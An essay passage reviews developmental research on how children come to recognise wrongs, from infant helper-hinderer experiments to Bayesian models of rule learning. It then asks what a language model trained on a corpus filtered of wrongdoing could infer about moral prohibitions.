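Children are also told about wrongs, and they soon talk about them too. In *The emergence of moral foundations in child language development*, Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2022) analysed recorded conversations between carers and children aged one to six. They searched about 356,000 sentences from children and 524,000 from carers for some 2,000 words with moral meanings, grouped similar sentences by computer, and asked people online whether samples from each group were about morality.

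Children spoke about care and harm from age one. Fairness and cheating made up 2% of their moral talk at age two, but more than 12% by age six. Within that topic, carers talked more about fairness and children more about cheating. Typical examples were a carer asking whether something was fair enough and a child insisting that he wasn't cheating. The same difference appeared in a separate set of recordings of four-year-olds from black and white families of different social classes.

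Ramezani and colleagues suggest that carers are trying to teach children to be fair. If so, the adults are teaching the standard, but the children are more interested in breaches of it. A child who insists he isn't cheating has probably just been accused of it, so some of this talk presumably comes from quarrels over games rather than lessons.

This is rather weak evidence about how children learn. The people who judged the samples often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the children's sentences that counted as moral was "he's dirty", which may have been about physical dirt. A count of sentences about cheating can't separate accusations from denials or from retellings of a story. The recordings do show that children can talk about wrongdoing before they have read anything, when most of what they know about it comes from home.

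### Displaced children in Colombia

The wrongs in these homes and games are small, and an adult is usually nearby. Plato's warning was about growing up among people who commit serious injustices, which he thought would ruin a person's judgement.

For *Moral Development in a Violent Society*, Posada and Wainryb (2008) interviewed 48 children aged six to nine and 48 adolescents aged 13 to 16 in and around Usme, a very poor district of Bogotá. Colombia's civil war had driven them all from their homes, and many no longer lived with their parents. Nearly half had found a dead body, 30% had seen someone killed, and 46% said someone had hit or punched them.

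The interviewers began with the standard questions of social domain theory. All 96 participants said that stealing and hurting people were wrong, and would be wrong even if there were no rules against them. Only one made an exception for stealing in a country where it was common. Most justified their answers by fairness or harm to the victim, and only about a fifth of their reasons referred to rules or punishment. Although they had seen a great deal of violence go unpunished, they didn't infer that violence was acceptable.

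These questions were easy, though. If everyone gives the same answer, the answers can't reveal small differences in judgement. The interviewers went on to tell three more difficult stories about a young person who sees a stranger with something valuable, such as a bike:

- Luis simply wants the bike, and he would have to wait eight months for his parents to buy him one.
- Juan needs a bike to deliver newspapers, so that he can help to feed his younger brothers and sisters.
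- Julio recognises the owner as one of the people who hurt his father and brother and forced his family to leave home.

Participants first predicted what would happen. For Juan, 85% expected a theft. For Julio, 57% expected a theft and another 28% expected him to attack the owner. Even for Luis, who had no need or grievance, 45% expected a theft. In Usme, that may have been a sensible guess. The participants' suspicion therefore only partly resembles that of Plato's experienced criminal, who suspects honest people without reason. Many also said they would take the bike themselves in the same position, so some predictions were partly about their own conduct.

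The interviewers then said that the character had stolen the bike, and later that he had also knocked the owner down and kicked him, asking each time whether this was okay. Nobody approved of what Luis or Juan did, and almost everyone condemned both without reservation. These children knew what hunger was like, and Posada and Wainryb had predicted more sympathy for Juan. Many adults would probably be more lenient towards someone who stole to feed his family.

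Participants judged revenge differently. About a fifth approved of what Julio did, with 19% accepting the theft and 21% the beating, and a few more were undecided. Their reasons changed more than their verdicts. Fairness or the victim's welfare accounted for about 65% of the reasons given for the stories about Luis and Juan, but only 27% for the story about Julio, where 39% of the reasons referred to rules or punishment. One participant thought the beating was wrong because the man's associates might come back and hurt the family worse. Judged by the verdict alone, this answer would have counted as a moral objection to revenge.

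In the first two stories, around 70% of participants expected the thief to feel guilty or ashamed, though often happy as well. In the revenge story, fewer than half expected guilt or shame.

These young people still judged stealing and hurting to be wrong in general, even in a case of real need, but some of them made an exception for enemies. They also expected other people to do wrong quite often. It is hard to say whether the war caused any of this, because Posada and Wainryb didn't interview a matching group of children who had lived in peace. They compare their results with American research in which children of eight and over disapproved of revenge unless they were unusually aggressive. But few of the American children can have lost their homes to the person they were judging, and if they had, perhaps a fifth of them would also have sided with Julio.

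Adolescents had seen more kinds of violence than the younger children, and they were more likely to expect Luis to steal (59% against 31%) and Julio to attack (38% against 18%). Posada and Wainryb suspect that longer exposure made the difference, since adolescents in peaceful places don't generally endorse revenge. That may be right, but adolescents also know more about how people behave, and interviews at one point in time can't separate the effects of age and exposure.

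### Violence and children's own behaviour

Posada and Wainryb asked children what they thought and didn't observe their behaviour, but other research links exposure to violence with behaviour more directly. *Warmth and reciprocity with mothers*, a study of young children in Colombia, summarises earlier findings on 1,235 children and adolescents from Bogotá. Those exposed to more violence in their communities showed more reactive aggression (angry responses to provocation) and more proactive aggression (aggression used to get something). A wish to retaliate could explain the reactive aggression, but not the proactive aggression.

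Children who suffer violence at home also tend to be more aggressive. *Resilience in Physically Abused Children* summarises earlier studies that found this in reports from caregivers, teachers and the children themselves. In some studies, the link remains after researchers account for other kinds of maltreatment and for violence the child witnessed. Studies also suggest that delinquency is 47% more common among maltreated children than among others.

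These findings suggest that heavy exposure to wrongdoing makes children behave worse, but they don't show how well those children recognise wrongs. Judging by the Colombian interviews, a boy who hits his classmates after his father has hit him probably knows that hitting is wrong. If so, more lessons telling him that are unlikely to help much, and he might need a safer home or practice in handling anger.

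### Children who bully and children who are also victims

Studies of bullying can compare children who only commit wrongs with children who both commit and suffer them. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims* covers 283 children aged four to nine. Its figures in the first section (99% of responses called the acts not okay, but 42% of the expected feelings were positive) are for all of these children, not just the bullies.

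The researchers identified bullies by showing children photographs of their classmates and asking who bullied others and who the victims were. They classed 31 children as bullies, 45 as bully-victims (who bullied others and were also victims), and 67 as uninvolved. They left the remaining children out of the main comparison because those children didn't fit clearly into a group or lacked reliable nominations.

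Bullies were no more likely than other children to expect to feel good about doing wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a child expected a positive feeling in every story, bullies and bully-victims both averaged 0.43. Uninvolved children averaged 0.57, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Expecting to enjoy doing wrong seems fairly normal at this age. Posada and Wainryb note that children up to about five or six tend to think wrongdoers feel happy, and that the same belief in late childhood or adolescence is a warning sign of behavioural problems.

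The bully-victims are particularly relevant to the claim that people learn from suffering wrongs, because they had been bullied themselves. In this study, they expected to feel just as good about hurting others as the other bullies did, and their teachers rated them as about equally aggressive. Some researchers had expected that being bullied would make them feel worse about hurting others.

That counts against the idea that suffering a wrong reliably puts children off committing it, though some children may still learn from being victims. Some uninvolved children may have learned from a bad experience years earlier, which the nominations wouldn't reveal. Some of the bully-victims may also have become victims because they picked fights and lost, in which case their suffering came too late to prevent the bullying.

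### Why there are no unexposed children to compare

To test whether exposure is necessary, researchers would need some children who had none, and the home observations show that they are unlikely to find any. Every infant whom Dahl's observers saw at all three ages hurt someone on purpose within seven and a half hours of filming. Parents could shield a child from violent stories and bullies, but they couldn't prevent her from ever slapping anyone.

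Correction is nearly as universal, but it is patchy. The infants in Dahl's study used force on someone 172 times, and their mothers stepped in only 94 of those times. Sometimes the mother was in another room. Five of the 26 infants received no correction from their mothers for harming anyone while an observer was there, but it would be a mistake to assume they had never been corrected.

The amount of correction also varies between cultures. Dahl mentions Jean Briggs, who observed Inuit families that rarely corrected very young children explicitly. If those children came to judge hitting wrong as early as American children do, explicit correction in infancy would be unnecessary for learning this, although the children would still have hit people and seen them get hurt.

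In practice, researchers compare children who have had more exposure to wrongdoing with children who have had less. These comparisons can provide evidence that exposure helps or harms, but the families usually differ in other ways too. *Known Risk Factors for Violence Predict 12-Month-Old Infants' Aggressiveness With Peers* reports such differences as early as infancy. Among 271 firstborn British infants, those who used more force on other infants tended to have mothers with a mood disorder during pregnancy or a history of conduct problems. Genes, stress or the way the mothers treated their babies could each partly explain this. If one of these infants later sees a lot of fighting at home and gets into fights at school, the fighting at home is only one of several possible causes.

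A child's aggression can also increase his exposure to violence, because a child who hits people gets hit back and may choose friends who fight.

Dahl proposes a larger study that would follow children into their third and fourth years to see whether those whose parents respond more sharply to harm than to spills learn the difference sooner. That would be a good test of whether this kind of correction helps, but it couldn't show whether a child has to do wrong to learn, because all the children in it would have done wrong.

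## What experiments with infants and children show

Experimenters, like observers, cannot find a child who has never encountered wrongdoing. They can, however, test babies who have seen very little of anything, or invent acts that no child has heard of and call them wrong. They can also decide at random which children see what. If the groups then behave differently, differences between their families are unlikely to be the reason.

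### Infants who reach for the helper

If babies can evaluate behaviour before they have any relevant experience, exposure isn't necessary for that part of moral competence. The best-known evidence that they can is *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007). Babies of six and ten months watched a "climber" repeatedly fail to get up a hill. Sometimes a triangle pushed the climber up from behind, and sometimes a square pushed it back down. The babies could then reach for either shape.

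All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper (Medical Xpress, 2007). If the younger babies had chosen at random, all 12 would have picked the helper in only about one in 4,000 such experiments. In a further experiment, babies preferred the helper to a neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer, so they seemed to be both drawn to helping and put off by hindering.

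The researchers concluded that the capacity to evaluate others is "universal and unlearned", as quoted in HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People*. They also stressed, in a passage quoted by the science journalist Jason Goldman, that the babies had no personal experience with the characters. If the researchers were right, a baby can take sides after witnessing a wrong, without having suffered one. Hamlin's later paper, *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers*, goes further, presenting evidence for an innate "moral core" that lasts throughout life and limits what later experience can change.

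But Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, argued that babies pick whichever character they associate with an eye-catching event. In the original show, the climber bounced when it reached the top, so the helper appeared at the most exciting moment. Scarf and colleagues found they could easily shift babies' preferences by changing such events.

In another puppet show by Hamlin and Wynn, one puppet helped a second to open a box and a third got in the way, and 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues tried twice to replicate this result, with a different team of experimenters each time, and failed both times (*Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, 2015).

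### A replication with a thousand babies

ManyBabies is a collaboration of infant laboratories that repeat well-known experiments together. For its fourth project, 37 laboratories showed about 1,000 babies a standard set of videos based on the hill experiment. Some babies saw a version with social characters, and others saw a non-social version. Hamlin helped run the project, even though it could have contradicted her own earlier findings.

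In the experiment reported in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, babies of every age tested chose the helper no more often than the hinderer. The paper concludes that the preference for helpers in this experiment is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

Michael Frank, one of the researchers involved, considered several explanations for this in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). The original finding may have been a fluke, or the babies may have been responding to something other than helping. But the project also tested a great many babies with only one set of videos, which may have been too fast for them, so the result may reflect the videos rather than what babies prefer. Frank took little comfort in this last explanation. Experts had worked together to design the best version of the experiment they could, and if babies do prefer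 helpers, the experts evidently don't know how to elicit that preference reliably.

One failed replication, even a very large one, also has to be weighed against the other studies. In *Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, Margoni and Surian combined published and unpublished results and estimated that about two in three infants choose the kinder character. An update that includes the ManyBabies result, *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, covers 4,036 infants and puts the estimate at 64%. That is a modest preference, since babies choosing at random would pick the kinder character half the time. The same figure would result if 28% of babies reliably preferred helpers and the rest were guessing.

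The update also found smaller effects in studies with larger samples. That often happens when small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, although the update found no evidence of such a bias. Small studies might also get larger effects because experienced experimenters run them with more care. The average is probably too high, but the true figure is unlikely to be exactly 50%.

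### What the babies might be evaluating

More recent experiments suggest that any such preference is fragile. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) tested 141 babies over Zoom. A puppet lost its ball, and another puppet either returned it or took it away. The babies looked more at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered.

Woo and colleagues then introduced puppets that acted out of character one time in five. When the inconsistent act came last, babies preferred the more helpful puppet in one of the planned analyses but not in others. When it came first, they showed no preference. Even parents who usually hand toys back sometimes take one away, so a baby who loses track after a single lapse would have trouble evaluating the people she lives with.

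Babies may also be learning about relationships rather than character. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) points out that an infant who notices a change from helping to hindering may be tracking how one character feels about another. On this reading, the baby who watched the hill show learned that the triangle cares about the climber, which isn't a moral evaluation. Woo and colleagues cite several studies in which babies expected a character to treat strangers the same way, and this is harder to explain as learning about relationships.

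### Five-day-old newborns

A six-month-old has had half a year to watch people help each other, so even a reliable preference at that age could have been learned. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) therefore tested five-day-old babies in a maternity unit, in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*.

Eighteen newborns saw two films side by side. In both, a grey ball seemed to be trying to move up a slope. A second ball pushed it to the top in one film and to the bottom in the other. The newborns looked at the helping for 46 seconds on average and at the hindering for 30, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at the helping. Another 18 newborns saw films in which the first ball never moved by itself, so it had no apparent goal to help or hinder. They showed no clear overall preference, which suggests that upward movement alone doesn't explain the first group's preference.

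Geraci and colleagues repeated the helping experiment with 18 more newborns, and again 14 looked longer at the helping. They had also planned to repeat the control, but Geraci moved to another university and lost access to newborns. So far, the same team has run all of these experiments, with 18 babies in each group. The history of the hill experiment is a good reason to wait for other laboratories to repeat them.

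People can also look longer at something without approving of it, as adults do when they slow down to look at car crashes. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence does not show innate morality, because babies might prefer characters who go along with others' goals without judging anyone to be good.

Some babies probably do favour helpers in some displays, and they may notice the difference between helping and hindering before they could have learned it. If so, they have a head start on noticing, the first part of moral competence. This is much less than a moral sense, because babies could favour helpers without thinking that hindering was forbidden, or that it would still be wrong if everyone did it. The infants in Dahl's home observations also slapped people who had done nothing to them.

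The babies had already seen the hindering when they reached for a character, so these experiments show at most that infants can evaluate a wrong the first time they witness one. They can't show how infants would judge wrongs they had never witnessed.

### Condemning an act on an adult's word

Experiments with older children can answer that question, because an adult can tell them that something is wrong. Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017), in *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, showed 120 seven-year-olds pictures of aliens doing 12 unfamiliar things, such as covering their heads with sticks or sprinkling blue water into a puddle. None of the acts hurt anyone. The children said whether each act was wrong or OK.

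Rottman and colleagues divided the children into four groups of 30. One group heard only a short description of each act. A second group also heard that the act was disgusting and gross, and a third that it was angering and irritating. The fourth heard no such remarks but sat in a room that smelled of fart spray, because some psychologists think feeling disgusted can make an act seem wrong.

Hearing that an act was disgusting multiplied the odds that a child called it wrong by about 2.9, and hearing that it was angering did so by about 3.1. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so going from 25% to 50% multiplies them by three. These estimates are rough, and the true multiplier for either remark could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to about 7. The smell had a smaller effect, which could easily have been due to chance.

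In a second experiment, 30 other seven-year-olds heard reasons that sounded more like moral principles. An adult told them that an act hurt others, was unfair, hurt the aliens themselves, or was weird and went against how things should be. These children condemned about seven of the 12 acts, while those who had heard that the acts were disgusting or angering condemned about four and a half.

How well the reason fitted the act made no detectable difference. The children accepted absurd reasons, such as that painting one's face white hurts others, about as readily as ones that fitted fairly well, such as that filling a forest with cotton balls hurts others. The alien setting may have made them more credulous, since they couldn't know whether face paint was poisonous on that planet.

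About three months later, 28 of the 30 children came back and judged the same pictures for an experimenter they had never met, who gave no reasons. They now condemned only four or five of the acts, but their odds of calling an act wrong were still 2.4 times those of the children in the first experiment who had heard only descriptions. So at least some of them hadn't just been trying to please the experimenter. This comparison is weaker than the others because Rottman and colleagues hadn't randomly assigned children to the two experiments.

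The children's explanations are less impressive than their verdicts. Children who had heard that the acts were disgusting mentioned disgust in only 6% of their explanations. About half of all the explanations in the first experiment referred to harm to others, unfairness or obstruction, even though the pictures showed no victims. The children in the second experiment mostly repeated the reasons they had heard, except for weirdness, but after three months their explanations no longer matched those reasons. Some of their verdicts lasted, so in Burnyeat's terms these children had kept "the that" but had lost "the because", or never had it.

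What an adult said about an act was therefore enough to make children believe it was wrong, even though they had never committed it, suffered it or seen anyone condemn it. Some heard only that the act was disgusting, with no mention of a victim. But these seven-year-olds already knew what "wrong" meant, and they had years of experience of grabbing, hitting and being told off. The experiment shows that children can extend their moral beliefs to new acts through being told, but it can't show whether they could acquire their first moral beliefs that way alone.

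The experiment also shows a danger in relying on what adults tell children. The children learned to condemn harmless acts, and a child who has only an adult's word can't easily find out that the adult is mistaken. A child who had watched the aliens for a while might have noticed that none of them minded the face paint.

### Telling that leaves room for an answer

The children in Rottman's study only listened, but adults also argue with children and ask them to explain themselves. Li (2022), in *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action*, had children aged four to five and a half decide how to divide things between story characters. A puppet either agreed or disagreed with each child's idea, and either asked for a reason or didn't. Both disagreement and requests for reasons led children to make fairer decisions.

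This matters for the argument that children need to do wrong to learn from correction. A child in Li's experiment could propose an unfair division, hear an objection and think again before anyone had lost anything. An unfair proposal in a story is hardly a transgression, but the puppet could still object to it. The experiment tested children soon after the conversation, so it provides little evidence about how fairly they would divide their own sweets a month later.

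Young children also notice whether an adult is stating a rule. In another of Li's experiments, three-and-a-half-year-olds helped set up a tea party. They followed someone's choices more often when she said "we always use this kind of plate" than when she said she felt like using it. This readiness to follow rules makes it effective to teach children by telling them, although the rule about plates is a convention rather than a moral rule.

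### Noticing the victim

What children have already heard can also change what they see in an event. In *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020) showed videos to 32 three-year-olds, 34 four-year-olds and 64 students while a camera tracked their eyes. In the last scene, a woman reached for a drawing or clay sculpture in front of another woman and began to destroy it with her hands.

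All the viewers saw this same scene, but a narrator had given them different rules. Some had heard that each work belonged to the woman who made it and that only she could destroy it, so they saw a woman lose something that was hers. Others had heard that the works belonged to nobody and that players had to tear them with a ruler or squash them with a block, so they saw someone play a game incorrectly.

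Viewers of all ages looked more at the second woman when she was a victim than when she was a bystander. Their pupils, which widen with emotional arousal, also responded differently to the two kinds of transgression. The victim showed no distress, so the children must have used what they had heard about ownership to work out who was being wronged.

The evidence on arousal is weaker than the evidence on gaze. Yucel and colleagues intended to compare pupils at identical moments but ended up using different ones, because reaching for a drawing is already suspicious if it belongs to someone else, but not if it belongs to nobody. Pupil size also doesn't show which emotion a viewer felt. Viewers whose gaze differed more between the two situations tended to have larger changes in pupil size, but it's unclear whether being upset made them look at the victim or looking at her upset them.

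By age three, children look at the victim, at least when an adult has explained whose drawing it is. They must do so if social domain theorists are right about how children learn. A three-year-old who hadn't heard the explanation would have seen the same act but might have learned nothing about property from it.

### Learning an act and performing it

Watching someone do something wrong can also teach a child how to do it. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Albert Bandura and his colleagues let nursery-school children watch an adult punch, kick and hammer an inflatable doll. When the children could later play with the doll, many copied the attack, including some of the adult's words.

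In 1965 Bandura published an experiment that separated what children had learned from what they chose to do. Each child saw one of three versions of a film in which a man attacked a doll. In one version the man was then praised and given treats, in another he was scolded and hit, and in the third nothing happened to him. Children who had seen him punished copied fewer of his acts than the others. Bandura then offered all the children rewards for showing what the man had done, and the difference between the groups disappeared.

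The children in Bandura's study who had seen the punishment learned the attack as well as the others, but they mostly held back from performing it until someone offered them a reward. A parent watching them play would have wrongly concluded that the film had taught them nothing bad. Knowledge and conduct also differed in the sticker study, but in the opposite direction, since those children knew the right thing to do and didn't do it.

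Plato allowed poets to show the wicked being punished, and Bandura's result suggests that such endings do discourage imitation. But the effect lasts only as long as the child expects punishment or doesn't expect a reward. Developers have to test separately whether the same holds for a language model that reads harmful text framed as a warning.

Bandura didn't establish whether the children thought the attack was wrong. Those who held back may have disapproved of it, or they may only have expected a scolding. It's also debatable whether the attack was wrong, since inflatable dolls are made to be knocked over and nobody was hurt. Researchers can't ethically show small children much worse than this, and their experiments usually last less than an hour. We can learn something about imitation from a child who copies a blow to a doll a few minutes after seeing it, but not much about how years in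 a violent home would affect her.

### Stories about liars and three-legged dogs

Most parents who want to teach with bad examples use stories that pair the wrongdoing with a lesson. In 2014 Kang Lee and his colleagues tested whether some classic stories of this kind work. They told children aged three to seven not to peek at a toy, then left them alone with it, and many peeked. An experimenter then read each child a story and asked whether the child had peeked.

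The story of George Washington, who is praised for admitting that he cut down his father's cherry tree, made children more honest. *Pinocchio* and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which lying ends badly, didn't noticeably do so. When researchers rewrote the Washington story to stress the bad consequences of lying, it no longer made children more honest.

Young Washington also does something wrong when he cuts down the tree, so the results don't show simply that good examples work and bad ones don't. His story differs because it shows a child what to do after a transgression and makes that look attractive. The children who had peeked were in much the same position as Washington, and a story about a liar who gets punished may only have reminded them that adults punish children. Lee and his colleagues measured one answer to one question, minutes after the story, so their results don't show whether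 *Pinocchio* helps children to recognise lies or whether the Washington story makes them more honest in the long run.

Children may also miss the lesson. In 2008, Marie-Louise Mares and Emily Acosta reported on kindergarten children who had watched a cartoon about prejudice, in which some dogs are wary of a three-legged dog and learn to accept him. Many of the children thought the lesson was about how to treat three-legged dogs. They had seen prejudice and seen someone overcome it, but hadn't connected either with how they treated other children. An adult could have explained the connection in a sentence, perhaps by mentioning a classmate who gets left out.

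## What formal models say about learning rules from clean examples

The seven-year-olds who condemned harmless alien customs had an adult to tell them what was wrong. A learner with less help might see only people behaving well and never hear that they could have behaved badly. A language model trained on a perfectly cleaned corpus would be in roughly this position. Probability theory can show how much such a learner could work out about the rules.

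### The size principle

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* (2021) that people learn many features of moral rules by ordinary statistical reasoning, mostly without noticing. He relies heavily on the size principle. Under this principle, when several hypotheses fit all the evidence and the smaller ones are contained in the larger, the evidence favours the smallest.

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with dice. A friend owns dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but a six-sided die lands on each of those numbers one time in six and a ten-sided die only one time in ten. The rolls are therefore (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely with a six-sided die as with a ten-sided one. They are only about 6 times as likely with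 a six-sided die as with a seven-sided one.

A hypothesis that allows *s* equally likely possibilities gives *n* examples that fit it a probability of (1/*s*)ⁿ. Each example that fits two hypotheses multiplies the advantage of the one that allows fewer possibilities, so a handful can be enough to favor it strongly. The learner combines this probability with how plausible each hypothesis seemed before the examples.

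### Ribbons on an island

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people reason like this about who has to obey a rule. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 cartoon creatures, some called Hibbles and some Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. The adults watched a video that identified four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule by wearing a ribbon. They then judged whether other creatures were breaking the rule.

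The island might ban ribbons for everyone or only for one group, such as Glerks. Suppose four randomly chosen offenders are all Glerks. If Glerks are a fifth of the population, this would be very unlikely under a general ban, and the size principle favours the narrow rule by (1/0.2)⁴, or 625 to 1. If Glerks are four fifths of the population, it would be much less surprising, and the odds are only 2.4 to 1.

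| Offenders' group, as a share of the island | Odds in favour of the narrow rule | Probability of the general rule for an unbiased learner | Adult judgements that applied the rule outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 71% |

Adults moved in the direction the principle predicts, but not nearly as far. They seem to have started out favouring rules that apply to everyone. Among 120 children who did a similar task, seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule only to the offenders' group in 33% of usable trials when that group was small and 18% when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, whatever the group's size.

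Learners need some leaning of this sort because the size principle alone would most favor the hypothesis that the rule covers only the four creatures in the video. A learner who believed that could never apply the rule to anyone else.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues had earlier used the principle in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* to explain why people distinguish doing harm from letting it happen. In *Learning social rules* (2016), participants learned a rule from examples in which someone's action caused a certain outcome. They extended the rule to similar acts, but not to cases where someone failed to prevent such an outcome. Since all the examples were acts, a rule against acts alone fitted them more tightly than one that also covered allowing the outcome.

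But as May points out, people often wrong each other by omission, such as by not paying debts or forgetting birthdays. To learn this statistically, a learner would need examples of omissions that people condemned, or examples of similar rules. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols found that people who had learned three rules against letting an outcome happen expected the next rule to be of the same kind.

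In all these experiments people learned from violations. A cleaned corpus would contain the opposite kind of example, people doing things that are allowed.

### An invented example with twelve kinds of act

Suppose people in a village can do 12 kinds of things. Hypothesis A is that the village permits all 12, and hypothesis B is that it forbids four of them. For now, assume that the villagers obey any rules they have and do each permitted kind of thing equally often.

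A visitor sees ten acts, all belonging to the eight kinds that both hypotheses permit. Each act had a probability of 1/8 under B and 1/12 under A, so the ten together are (12/8)¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely under B. If the visitor initially thought A and B equally likely, she should now be about 98% sure that the village forbids the four kinds that only A permits, although she hasn't seen anyone do them or heard anyone object to them.

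Now suppose she watches a film of the village from which an editor has cut every act of the four kinds. She would see only the other eight kinds whether or not the village forbids those four. Each act in the film has a probability of 1/8 under both hypotheses, so the same ten acts favour neither. The absence of an act is evidence of a prohibition only if the act would probably have appeared had it been allowed, and here the editor would have cut it anyway.

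A visitor who didn't know about the editor would still calculate 58 to 1. If the editor had removed exactly the forbidden acts, she would reach the right answer by luck. But she would be just as suspicious of anything else the editor had removed. The developers of Beam filtered sexual content and personal data out of their corpus, even though there is nothing wrong with most sex or most phone numbers.

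Real filters also miss things. If the editor missed a tenth of the acts of the four kinds, and the visitor knew this, ten clean acts would favour B by only about 1.6 to 1. She would need about 83 clean acts to reach 58 to 1 again. In a very large corpus, the absence of a kind of act could still be informative after imperfect filtering, as long as the learner had some idea of how much the filter missed.

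Villagers who always obey are also unrealistic. Real text often describes theft and murder, partly because people write about what is unusual. A newspaper reports a bank robbery but not the thousands of customers who waited in line. Even an unfiltered corpus is therefore a poor sample of how people behave, and it may omit a behavior only because the behavior is too dull to mention.

Reactions to wrongdoing provide much better evidence. Suppose a villager does one of the four things and someone rebukes him. Say the chance of a rebuke is 0.5 if the village forbids the act, since people let some offences pass, and 0.01 if the village permits it, since people occasionally scold each other for nothing. The rebuke then favours B by 50 to 1, almost as much as ten clean acts in an unedited sample. The act itself counts slightly against B.

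A rebuke also shows which act is forbidden. The visitor could use her ten clean acts to choose between A and B only because somebody had already told her which four things B forbids. If she knew only that the village might forbid some four of the 12 kinds of act, and her ten acts covered six kinds, 15 different sets of four would fit what she saw equally well.

By the same arithmetic, when nobody objects to a wrong act, the silence is evidence that the act is allowed. The chance of no rebuke is 0.99 under A and 0.5 under B, so each unrebuked act favours A by about 2 to 1, and six of them favour it by about 60 to 1. This can help a learner find the exceptions to a rule. May suggests that people learn to tolerate white lies partly because they see them go unpunished. A corpus without any lies would remove that evidence, and a model trained on it might disapprove even of acceptable deceptions,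 such as those used to plan a surprise party.

But scam emails and most racist jokes don't come with a rebuke. If a model reasoned like the visitor, large amounts of such text would teach it that fraud and racism were acceptable. That is a reason to delete examples of wrongdoing that nobody rebukes, or to add a rebuke as recontextualisation does, while keeping text in which people object.

But people don't always reason like the visitor. The displaced children in Colombia condemned violence even though they had seen it go unpunished, presumably because they had other evidence, such as what their families told them and how the victims looked.

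### Hearing only what is allowed

A learner might also hear rules about what people may do without seeing anyone follow or break them. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told 80 adults about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that contained only two rules. Half read that mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and the other half read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn.

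Adults who had read the permissions gave an average rating of 1.93, while those who had read the prohibitions gave an average of 5.74. So people can infer that something is forbidden without encountering any wrongdoing or prohibition.

People work out what a rule book leaves unsaid by making assumptions about whoever wrote it. If the writer knows the rules and wants to be helpful, a short list of permissions suggests that everything else is off limits, and a short list of prohibitions suggests that everything else is fine. One participant in the experiments reported in *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) reasoned that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that".

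Children aged four to six showed the same pattern less clearly. In Stegall and colleagues' experiment, after hearing the permissions, 23 of 34 said it was not okay to enter the green barn, a result narrowly consistent with chance. After hearing the prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay. Adults did not show the pattern entirely consistently either. In two of Gaus and Nichols's experiments, those who had learned only permissions answered no differently from chance.

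People also seem to use knowledge that the rules don't state. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), Nichols and Gaus found that participants were less inclined to treat an unmentioned act as allowed if it might do harm. A learner with no concept of harm couldn't make that distinction. If a model treated a short list of prohibitions as complete, it might conclude that anything its developers had forgotten to list was acceptable.

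Permissions are also more informative than examples of good behaviour. "Mice are allowed in the red barn" implies that somebody decides where mice may go, but a mouse walking into the red barn does not. A corpus cleaned of wrongdoing would consist largely of examples of good behaviour.

### Whether children know more than they could have learned

Moral nativists such as John Mikhail and Susan Dwyer think children need much less evidence because they are born with some moral principles. They adapt the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children master a grammar they could not have worked out from the sentences they hear, so part of it must be innate. Nativists say the same about subtle moral distinctions that children draw without being taught.

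In *Mechanisms of Moral Development*, Rottman and Young give an example from research on the trolley problem, in which a runaway train is about to kill five people. Most adults think it permissible to divert the train onto a track where it will kill one person, but not to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it. One explanation is that they accept harm as a side effect but not as a means. Many adults can't state this principle, so they can hardly have taught it to their children. Yet children of three to five make the same distinction in simplified versions of the story.

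If the nativists are right, a sheltered child is better off than the visitor to the village, because she already has some of the rules and mainly needs to learn which acts hurt people. But nativists think she still needs other people. Rottman and Young, who favour a form of nativism, argue that children can't use anyone's distress to learn that a victimless act, such as breaking a religious taboo, is wrong. Children have to learn that from what others say and do.

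Nichols replies that the stimulus isn't poor. The harms that people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so the size principle applies again. A boy might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or he might set off the fire alarm knowing that the noise will make her cry. If adults object mainly to intended harms, a child can reasonably infer that the rule covers only those. The philosopher Kim Sterelny adds that adults organise children's surroundings in ways that help them learn, and concludes that no persuasive version of the argument applies to morality.

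In *Is morality a gadget?* (2019), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes objects that nativists too readily treat abilities that appear early as innate. For example, newborns may cry when they hear crying because they have learned to associate the sound with their own distress, rather than from inborn sympathy. This would explain why they cry more at recordings of themselves than at recordings of other newborns.

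Heyes also points out that one study of two children is the only basis for the claim that parents rarely teach moral rules explicitly. Partington and colleagues cite the same study for this claim, so the weakness affects both sides.

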